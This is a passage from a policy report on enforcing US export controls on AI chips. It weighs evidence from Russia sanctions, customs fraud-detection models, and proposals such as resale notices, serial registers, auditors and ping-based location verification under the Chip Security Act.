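CSIS expected better software to create more work for BIS's agents. In 2022, analysts were already finding more companies to inspect than the staff could visit. CSIS therefore asked for another $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure offices, which brought its full proposal to $44.6 million a year. The $25 million figure alone leaves out much of the cost of acting on the results.

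The shortage has been especially serious along the routes chips take. When Lawfare published a proposal to reward whistleblowers, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS has since posted more officials abroad, but they also check many goods other than AI chips.

BIS can act on some leads without sending an inspector. It used customs data to identify foreign customers that were still exporting to Russia, then sent their U.S. suppliers "red flag" letters naming them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. It could send similar letters to server builders about resellers in Malaysia or Singapore. An honest seller could then stop the next order, and one that kept selling would find it hard to claim ignorance. But a letter would do little good if it reached an employee who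 was part of a diversion scheme, as prosecutors allege some Super Micro employees were.

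## How well has data-driven enforcement worked where it has been measured?

The main estimates of chip smuggling count the chips that got through. They do not compare smuggling before and after BIS bought better data, so they can't show whether the data helped. CSIS's claim that better tools could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive was a forecast rather than a measurement.

Enforcement has been measured better for other goods than for AI chips. Economists have studied Western efforts since 2022 to keep military goods out of Russia, and their results show how traders respond when governments close a route. Computer scientists have tested how well software can find false declarations by choosing which imports customs officers should open. Neither kind of study gives a percentage that applies to AI chips.

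### A watch list of tariff codes

The Common High Priority List, which the United States drew up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, covers the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. BIS published 38 items in July 2023 and later added seven more, and BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) contained 50 by February 2024. The top tiers cover chips and other electronics of kinds found in Russian missiles and drones. Lower tiers include bearings, optical parts and machine tools.

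The list uses six-digit tariff codes instead of ECCNs, so a bank in Turkey or a freight forwarder in Kazakhstan can compare it with ordinary shipping papers without knowing how U.S. law classifies the goods. But the codes are broad. BIS notes that they cover everything from EAR99 goods to chips under 3A090.

The list includes three of the four tariff codes for AI hardware but not 8473.30, the code for computer parts. Anyone who borrowed the list to look for AI chips would miss GPU boards shipped as parts.

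Because the list grew in stages, analysts could test its effect by comparing trade in newly added codes with trade in similar codes not yet on it. But governments tend to add goods that Russia is buying heavily, and those purchases might have fallen even without the listing. The data also cover only about two months after the list reached 50 items, because Russian customs records are missing from May 2024 onward, according to Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026).

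### How far did trade with Russia fall?

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared the EU's exports of sanctioned goods to Russia with its other exports from 2019 to 2024 and found that the embargo cut direct sales of high-priority goods by 93 percent.

Russia could still buy the same goods elsewhere, so the total matters more. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records through 2023. They studied about 6,000 product codes, far more than the priority list contains, and compared imports that Western governments had banned with imports that they had not:

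- Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55 percent.
- Imports of banned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 percent.
- Total imports of banned products, from all countries, fell by 27 percent.

Other suppliers and routes made up for about half of the loss. Banned and unbanned imports had followed similar trends before the invasion, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the difference.

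The same team also checked whether goods were entering Russia unrecorded. Companies that had relied on later-banned imports lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies, and the loss was about 20 percent in science and technology. If smuggling had fully replaced the banned imports, those companies should have lost much less.

Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of priority-list goods fell by more than half for an extended period. The tracker, from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, relies on what Russia's trading partners report. About 75 percent of the listed goods now come from China.

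CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* is more pessimistic, concluding that Russia's total imports of sensitive goods largely recovered within a year. The choice of goods and starting month may explain part of the disagreement. Russia seems to have stockpiled chips before the invasion, when its monthly imports of top-tier goods from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million to $63 million. A comparison that starts from that peak will show a larger fall than one that starts earlier.

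The recovery in dollar value is also consistent with Egorov and colleagues' 27 percent figure, because they compared banned goods with other goods. If Russia's other imports were growing, imports of banned goods could return to their old level and still be well below where they would have been without the bans.

Averages overstate how well sanctions restrict the goods a buyer wants most. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of a third of sanctioned products, but of two-thirds of strategic ones. Buyers will work hardest to replace what they need most, which for many Chinese AI companies is advanced chips.

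### New suppliers or the same goods by a longer route?

When China sells Russia more of a listed product, the extra goods may have been made in China, or they may be Western goods passing through. Russian customs declarations record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. Egorov and colleagues used these declarations and found that rerouted goods accounted for almost all of the extra imports from friendly countries. About two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in countries that had banned the sales.

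Ito found much less rerouting. When a country's imports of a product from the EU rose by 1 percent, its exports of that product to Russia generally rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 percent. But Ito acknowledges that annual statistics with six-digit codes cannot fully separate re-exports from local products. The declarations are better evidence on this point, even though some importers may have given a false origin.

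A third measure classifies goods by the company whose product they are. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) found that almost half of Russia's imports of military inputs in the first ten months of 2023 were goods made on behalf of companies from sanctioning countries. This measure is the most useful for AI chips because Nvidia designs them but other companies make them.

*The Eurasian Roundabout*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025), found that about half of the extra exports that the EU and the United Kingdom recorded to the Caucasus and Central Asia in 2022 and 2023 never appeared in the destination countries' import records. An earlier version of the research, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), explained that the goods were supposed to cross Russia on their way to its neighbors. It also found that traders had probably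 relabeled some sanctioned goods as similar exempt ones.

Trade through these neighbors offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' overall effect, but more than 50 percent of the effect on many individual products. A small total therefore doesn't rule out serious evasion for a particular product. The equivalent check for AI chips would be to look for servers that Taiwan recorded as exports to Malaysia but Malaysia never recorded as imports. The comparison with China's records, which produced the $3.2 billion gap, covers only shipments from Malaysia to China.

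### What happened after governments targeted a route?

India is the sharpest example. In an average month of 2023, it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of goods in the tier that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Sales rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, according to Risinger and colleagues. In July, the U.S. deputy Treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for such trade. By September, sales had fallen to $7 million.

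A fall of 95 percent in one month, soon after a threat to the banks, is unlikely to be chance. But this is a single case without a comparison group, and Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also played a small part. They do not report that trade data prompted the threat. The case is therefore good evidence that threatening banks can work, but only weak evidence that better data would improve enforcement.

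Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade* cites Financial Times figures showing that Turkish exports of dual-use goods to Russia and its neighbors fell 40 percent in the first quarter of 2024, to $93 million. Because the figure includes the neighbors, Turkish sellers had not simply rerouted the goods through those countries. But India's sales were growing at the time. The drop in Turkish exports was about $62 million, less than India sold in June alone, although the two figures cover different sets of goods.

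After India's sales collapsed, Thailand's exports of listed goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which the KSE Institute had Thai data. That is far below India's peak, so at most part of India's trade moved to Thailand. CSIS sees a general pattern of one country's sales falling and another's rising, but the timing only loosely matched particular sanctions.

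Routes can also become longer without changing country. Bjørtvedt (2025), of the Norwegian firm Corisk, reports that closing the gap through Belarus pushed evaders onto longer routes. That is still a partial success, because longer routes cost more and involve more people who might reveal the evasion.

Sanctions evaders may find it easier to replace a trading company than the country they ship through. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* describes short-lived trading firms, mostly in Hong Kong and mainland China, and says new ones appear soon after the U.S. Treasury sanctions the old ones. Yet ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports on research that found the same small group of Hong Kong firms repeatedly handling European components. Samuel Bickett, a co-author of that research, blamed Ukraine's allies for acting slowly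 and failing to coordinate on which suppliers to sanction. The two accounts are compatible because a firm has little reason to change its name until a government sanctions it.

The most encouraging result comes from Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026), who studied EU bans on exports of military goods. At first the bans raised the cost of trade by only 19 percent, far less than a fully enforced ban would. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then brought exports down to 8 percent of their pre-war level. Because the two measures came at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

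Some broader evidence supports putting pressure on banks. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used records of individual transactions and found that trade sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the West but pushed some of it toward countries such as China and India. They also found that financial sanctions, such as cutting Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment network, reduced trade with both groups of countries.

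### What can prices show?

If smuggling becomes harder, smugglers should charge more. The KSE Institute's second tracker, by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), tests this with a *price premium*, the extra amount that Russia pays for a product compared with other buyers:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price others pay) − 1

In 2025, Russia paid China about four times as much for listed goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300 percent. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war.

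The figures differ because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a Chinese part normally sells for $10, similar parts sell for $30 worldwide, and Russia pays $40. Russia then pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price. Anyone quoting a premium for AI chips should name the benchmark.

Even a well-defined premium may not measure enforcement. Russia was already paying China extra in 2021, and the premium did not jump when the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023. Goods in the top two tiers, which enforcement agencies care about most, had the smallest premiums on Chinese sales. Computer-controlled machine tools had a premium of nearly 300 percent, but they were the only tier in which Russia's imports had grown. The likely reason is that Russia badly wanted the tools and had few other sellers.

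Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about cause, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how one averages prices and treats outliers. Emlinger and Lefebvre give a broader and simpler figure, a 15.7 percent rise in Russia's import prices between the first and second quarters of 2022. Russia's new suppliers were generally in cheaper countries, so the rise probably reflects sellers charging Russia more.

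A price premium for AI chips would be easier to calculate because an H100 is the same product in Shenzhen and Tokyo, whereas a single tariff code can cover parts worth $1 and parts worth $1,000. Analysts could compare the price of one server model in both cities on the same day, adjusting for the smuggled machine's lack of a warranty. They would still need to know how many were sold, because growing demand also raises prices.

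| Measure for AI chips | What successful enforcement should do | What else could have that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price in China compared with elsewhere | Raise it | More demand, or an end to lawful sales |
| Number of chips on offer in China | Lower it | Sellers moving to private chat groups |
| China's server imports by a targeted route | Lower them without raising others | Importers mislabeling the goods |
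| Time from order to delivery | Lengthen it | A worldwide chip shortage |

Nvidia's November 2026 halt to licensed sales is an example of the first problem. If smuggled H200s become more expensive in China this winter, the halt may be the reason, even if officials have caught nobody new.

Changes in shipping routes are easier to study if analysts choose a comparison group in advance. To judge the November 2026 rule, they could track China's recorded server imports from the five countries the rule added to the controls and from other countries, then do the same for electronics that the controls don't cover. If only server imports from the five countries fell, and those from other countries did not rise to match, that would suggest the rule had worked. However, BIS chose the five countries for their high risk, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

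### How well does software choose what to inspect?

Customs services have tested how well software finds false import declarations. Researchers usually fix the share of shipments to inspect, such as the 1 percent that a model ranks as most suspicious. They then measure *precision*, the share of inspected shipments that turn out to be fraudulent, and *recall*, the share of all fraudulent shipments that the inspections catch.

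An early case is DATE, a fraud-detection model that researchers working with Nigeria's customs service and the World Customs Organization published in 2020. About 2.24 percent of the declarations in their test data were fraudulent. When the model selected 1 percent of declarations for inspection, 92.7 percent of those selected were fraudulent.

In a batch of 100,000 declarations, 2,240 would be fraudulent. Officers who opened the 1,000 that DATE ranked highest would find 927 frauds, a recall of 41 percent, compared with about 22 frauds if they chose at random. Even a perfect model could reach only 45 percent, because 1,000 inspections can uncover at most 1,000 of the 2,240 frauds. DATE caught a somewhat larger share of the lost revenue, 49.3 percent, because it also ranked shipments by how much tax was at stake.

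*GraphFC* (2023) applies the same two measures to data from three customs services, unnamed for confidentiality. The model uses the tariff code, importer, value, quantity, date and taxes paid, most of which have a counterpart in an AES filing. It addresses a common shortage of confirmed examples to learn from, which arises because officers know the truth only about shipments they have inspected. If officers have always ignored one kind of fraud, a model trained on their inspections may miss it too.

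These tests used past records, so they cannot show how quickly smugglers would learn what the software flags and change their declarations. A field trial would provide stronger evidence, especially if officers inspected some shipments chosen by the model and others chosen by experienced colleagues, without knowing which were which.

The results probably carry over poorly to AI chips, mainly because diversion is much rarer than customs fraud. DATE's selections contained about 41 times as much fraud as a random sample. If a model achieved the same 41-fold increase in the earlier example of 200 diverted shipments in a million, only about one in 120 of the shipments it selected would be diverted.

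BIS also has few confirmed cases for training a model. Customs fraud is in the declaration when the importer files it, but the filing for a server that a reseller later diverts may contain no error for a model to find.

### Are AI chips easier or harder to track than goods for Russia?

The small number of suppliers is the best reason for optimism about enforcement. CSIS argues that the concentration of advanced chipmaking made the 2018 controls on the Chinese company ZTE easier to enforce than most, and ZTE was close to bankruptcy within months. Many countries can make bearings and simple electronic parts, but one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips that smugglers want. However, ZTE's suppliers only had to stop selling to one well-known customer, while smuggled chips pass through many small resellers after Nvidia sells them.

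China also can't turn to an outside supplier as Russia turned to China. Egorov and colleagues found that real substitution, as opposed to rerouting, was limited even for Russia, which had a large industrial power in China willing to sell to it. The chip controls target China itself, and the main chip designers outside China are American.

How much this matters depends on how replaceable the goods are. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) describes crude oil as one extreme. After the EU embargo and the G7 price cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports to sanctioning countries fell by about 91 percent, but its total exports barely changed because other buyers took the oil. For specialized industrial goods, the paper assumes, but does not measure, that 50 to 80 percent of the lost trade stays lost. AI chips are much closer to these goods than to crude oil.

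The high price of AI chips helps smugglers. If evasion adds 19 percent to the cost, as the early EU bans did, a $300,000 server costs $57,000 more, and a Chinese company with no good alternative may well pay. India's record monthly sales to Russia, $137 million, equal the price of only about 460 such servers. At 130 kilograms each, those servers would weigh about 60 tonnes, which one large cargo plane could carry. Smugglers of AI chips therefore need fewer trucks, warehouses and border crossings than Russia's suppliers do for goods of the same value, and they can change routes faster.

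Smuggling is also harder to detect where there is more lawful trade. A sudden jump in Kazakhstan's purchases of military electronics stands out because the country used to buy so little, but the KSE Institute says it cannot separate smuggling from ordinary trade in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Turkey, which buy far more. Smuggled AI servers are similarly hard to distinguish from lawful trade in Malaysia and Singapore.

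Political differences between the Russia sanctions and the chip controls may matter most. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) found in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* that Russia-friendly countries were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia after the war began, so officials had some idea where to look. Almost every country in Asia trades heavily with China, so friendliness is a much poorer clue to where chips are being diverted. Egorov and colleagues' data cover 35 governments that banned exports to Russia, while Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce U.S. chip controls. The threat that worked on Indian banks rests on an order about Russia's military industry. To use it against chip smugglers, Washington would have to threaten banks in Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong, including some that also finance lawful data centers.

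## Would new reporting duties or location checks supply the missing records?

Some U.S. export filings have a blank or false classification, and resales abroad produce no U.S. filing at all. The main proposals for filling these gaps are reporting duties, which depend on sellers telling the truth, and location checks, which use a signal from the chip. The signal is harder to fake than a seller's report, but it doesn't show who owns or uses the chip.

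### An ECCN on every filing

The smallest change would be to require either an ECCN or "EAR99" in every filing. Exporters may now leave the ECCN field blank for many ordinary goods. Under the new rule, AES could reject any filing that left the field blank.

Exporters of H100s already have to report the classification code, so their duties would not change. But unlawful blanks would be easier to find if no exporter could lawfully leave the field empty. The change would also help prosecutors, because a false "EAR99" is harder to explain away than an empty field. The Census Bureau could lengthen the field too, so that filers no longer had to put ".z" in the description.

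The change would make searches of AES more reliable, but it would probably stop very little smuggling because it would not address false codes or servers that never enter the United States. Companies that sell harmless goods would bear most of the cost.

### Notice of resales

Grunewald and Fist's proposal for CNAS addresses the bigger gap by having companies notify BIS of large re-exports and transfers. Exporters who use the Notified Advanced Computing exception already give BIS advance notice, so the proposal would add notices from resellers abroad.

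Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys 50 servers and notifies BIS that it is selling 20 of them to a data center in Malaysia. The reseller should have 30 left. If an inspector finds only four, the reseller has to explain the 26 missing servers, even if BIS doesn't know where they went. BIS can also ask the Malaysian data center whether the 20 arrived.

Smugglers could evade a duty to report large sales by splitting them into smaller ones. If the duty began at 100 chips, a smuggler could move 2,400 H100s in 25 sales of 96 without filing a notice. BIS could add up each buyer's purchases over a year, but smugglers who use shell companies would spread their purchases across several of them. BIS would have to combine the purchases of all companies with the same owner, and it often can't tell who the owner is.

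Foreign resellers might also ignore the duty. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, but criminal cases need an indictment and extradition through the Justice Department. Cutting off the resellers' supply may work better than penalties. BIS could number each notice and forbid server builders to sell to a reseller that had not filed notices for its earlier sales. Carriers already work under a similar rule for AES numbers.

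### A register of serial numbers

A central register would record who owns each chip and where it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining such a register with technical location checks. The manufacturer could enter each serial number, and every later owner could add its name and the chip's address.

A chip registry would let an official who found an H100 in Shenzhen look up its last registered owner instead of following invoices through four companies. It would also give inspectors visiting a data center a list of the chips that should be there, which AES filings cannot provide.

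A smuggler would leave a diverted chip listed in the register at its old address, but the false entry would still be useful because it would identify the company that has to explain the chip's absence. Copied labels are a bigger problem. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on replicas, so inspectors would need to read the number electronically from a working chip. The register would also be missing many chips from the start, since nobody is likely to register those that smugglers have already taken to China.

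### Outside auditors

BIS has too few people to compare all these documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors, a company's own compliance staff or BIS could trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data center. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities use a similar method. No accreditation system for export auditors exists yet.

The auditor would first check that the license or exception, ECCN, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement agree, and would then compare them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

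A modest sample can reveal a large diversion if the papers are honest. Suppose a company has diverted 5 percent of its chips, and an auditor traces 60 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one diverted chip is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If forged papers get four out of five diverted chips past the auditor, each chip in the sample has only a 1 percent chance of revealing diversion, and the auditor's chance of finding any diversion falls to about 45 percent.

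The choice of auditor matters as much as the sample size. Besides the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors. Having BIS assign the auditors would also help, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

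### How response time limits distance

A technical check can avoid some of this paperwork. In delay-based, or *ping-based*, location verification, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange.

The time limits how far away the chip can be. According to *AI compute governance*, light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, and a signal in optical fiber covers at most about 200. The signal has to go there and back, so:

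maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If the signal travels through fiber at 200 kilometers per millisecond, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fiber, so a stricter check would assume 300 kilometers per millisecond and put the limit at 1,500 kilometers.

A server in Singapore could time the reply from a chip that should be in a data center near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. The fastest possible reply through fiber takes 3 milliseconds, and a real one might take 8. An 8-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds by fiber or 17 by radio.

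A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the network may have been busy. Network delays can only lengthen the reply time, so officials should repeat the test and use the fastest result. They also need servers close to the chips. Hanoi is only about 860 kilometers from Shenzhen, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which city the chip was in.

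Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. Another way to verify location is to check which machines a server normally communicates with. One expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* said that a smuggler would have to move the whole "neighborhood" of machines to defeat this method. A smuggler who diverts an entire order might move all the machines together.

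### Stolen keys and silent chips

The timing in a location check is hard to fake, but the chip's identity may be easier to fake because it is verified with a secret key stored in the hardware. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the key. A smuggler could then put the key in another device near Kuala Lumpur, which would respond on time while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its small physical differences instead. Their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but a national system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands.

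A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The checks would reveal just as little about a chip on a closed network in China.

A chip that stops responding to location checks can still be a useful lead. Suppose officials check 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them and taken them offline. Of the other 99,000, 2 percent, or 1,980 chips, are unresponsive because of repairs and outages. About one in three unresponsive chips is then a diverted one. If owners must explain any gap longer than a month, and this clears nine-tenths of the chips that weren't diverted, the share rises to about five in six. These rates are invented, but they show why an unresponsive chip may be a much better lead than an odd export filing.

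If a Malaysian data center sold its chips to a Chinese company's local subsidiary and left them in the same racks, location checks would not detect the change of ownership, but a record of the sale might.

### How do the methods compare?

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most detailed comparison in 2026, in *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise told Tavenner they judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

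The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is plausible, because each inspection needs a trip while a server can ping thousands of chips. IAPS estimated that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of three AI servers. BIS would also have to pay people to investigate the leads.

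The result is less certain than the number of scenarios suggests. The ranking holds across the costs and detection rates the researchers assumed, but the scenarios can't show whether those assumptions are right. Feldgoise himself said that ping-based checks have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

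Avellar and Grunewald rated similar methods for effectiveness. Their ratings are their own judgment and not test results.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Not one of CSET's five kinds |
| On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Video inspections | Medium | No |
| Sending chips back for inspection | High | No |
| Delay-based checks | High | Yes |

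Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials require owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection at short notice, which would be difficult for an owner whose chips are in another country. CSET, however, found that "mail-in" inspections are not secure enough. The short notice may explain part of the disagreement, if CSET had a slower procedure in mind.

Avellar and Grunewald also classify delay-based checks and return requests as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses them to verify export controls. The "high" ratings for these two methods are therefore forecasts, whereas on-site inspections have a long track record.

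### What does the November 2026 rule require?

A license requirement already in force will supply some new records. It took effect on November 19 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

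A reseller that sends servers from Singapore to Malaysia still files nothing in AES, but it now generally has to apply for a license first. The application gives BIS the names of the buyer and seller before the sale, though it doesn't prove that the shipment took place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the exemption for U.S.-owned buyers conditional on reporting, and according to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. A Singapore reseller that relies on the exemption to supply an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia therefore has to report, or the sale is unlicensed.

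This is close to what Grunewald and Fist wanted, but it applies to a narrower group of buyers, probably those least likely to divert chips. The reports could still be useful, because smugglers now have a reason to pose as American companies. Two of the men in the Gatekeeper case ran technology companies in Texas and New York. BIS could ask the supposed American parent whether it knew about an order. Reports would help inspectors most if they included serial numbers and the data center's address.

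The rule also creates duties after delivery. If a data center later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even if the original sale didn't require one. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one. The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

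Foreign governments also have a new reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia and Singapore might therefore share more customs records than they do now.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. But BIS has to administer it, and will receive more paperwork before it has hired most of the staff it requested. The public can comment until mid-January 2027, so the details may change.

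### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location verification through the annual defense bill, which is not yet law. Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the text includes the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

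The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirement would cover a server built in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia, which AES does not.

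The committee's version leaves the most important choice, how to check chips' locations, to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes options ranging from facility inspections and company attestations to pings. Commerce would again be relying on companies' word if it accepted attestations, but requiring pings could give BIS leads that do not depend on what a reseller declares.

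Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. That criticism is fair, because advance notice gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, but Commerce could act before they expire.

As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the bill covered chips under 3A090 and 4A090 and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. BIS would then learn about a problem only when a company judged the evidence credible. A company that didn't want to lose a customer might demand stronger evidence before reporting.

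BIS has previously named delay-based checks as one way for data center operators to show that their chips had stayed in the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the authorization for trusted data centers that required operators to show this. The authorization was part of the Biden-era rule that BIS has now withdrawn.

### Objections from Nvidia and other exporters

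The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

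Nvidia's own products are better evidence than Foster's memory. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require non-U.S. "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is free.

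The announcement is strong evidence that location checks are feasible, but it doesn't show that they work against an owner who wants to cheat. The coverage is also small compared with the 136,000 or more Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. The new requirement could make it harder for smugglers to run a real cloud company as a front, but it may miss shell companies that buy a few servers from a reseller and never rent out computing power.

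Location checks would probably require little of manufacturers. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only a firmware update because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Data centers would have more to do, since they would have to let the chips reach an outside server. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies might not allow that and may need inspections instead.

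Some critics also think the checks would be harmful. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that the act was unworkable and risked doing more harm than good. Others compare the act with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the U.S. government a way to read private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that location verification doesn't need a decryption key. It also says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

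The reply is convincing about private messages, because a delay check measures how long a chip takes to respond, and officials do not need to see the data it is processing. But new firmware can have flaws, and outside experts should test it before the government makes it compulsory. The answer would also change if Congress or BIS later asked for a way to switch chips off remotely.

Foreign buyers may be harder to reassure. A Malaysian company may not care whether its chips report to Nvidia or to Washington if Nvidia has to pass on anything suspicious, so exporters could lose some sales to foreign rivals. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool suggests that it does not expect to lose many, at least among neoclouds. Limiting what the check reveals would help reassure buyers, since knowing only that a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore reveals very little about the customer's business.

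### The proposals compared

The costs and gaps in the table are partly inferences from how each proposal would work.

| Proposal | Gap filled | Gap left open | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN on every filing | Lawful blanks in AES | False codes, and chips that never enter the United States | Small for each filing, but mostly paid by sellers of ordinary goods | Reasoning from how AES works |
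| Notice of resales | Re-exports and in-country transfers | Resellers who lie, split orders or file nothing | Paperwork for each sale, and BIS staff to review it | Reasoning from known smuggling routes |
| Register of serial numbers | Each chip's last known owner and address | Owners who don't update it, copied labels, chips sold earlier | A secure database, and updates at every sale | Reasoning from how investigators trace chips |
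| Outside auditors | Documents that nobody now compares | Good forgeries and lenient auditors | Auditors' fees, and an accreditation system | Authors' rating of "low" for document checks |
| Delay-based location checks | Where a working, connected chip is | Silent chips, stolen keys, changes of owner or user | Under $1 million for the software, plus investigations | CSET's simulations and authors' rating of "high" |
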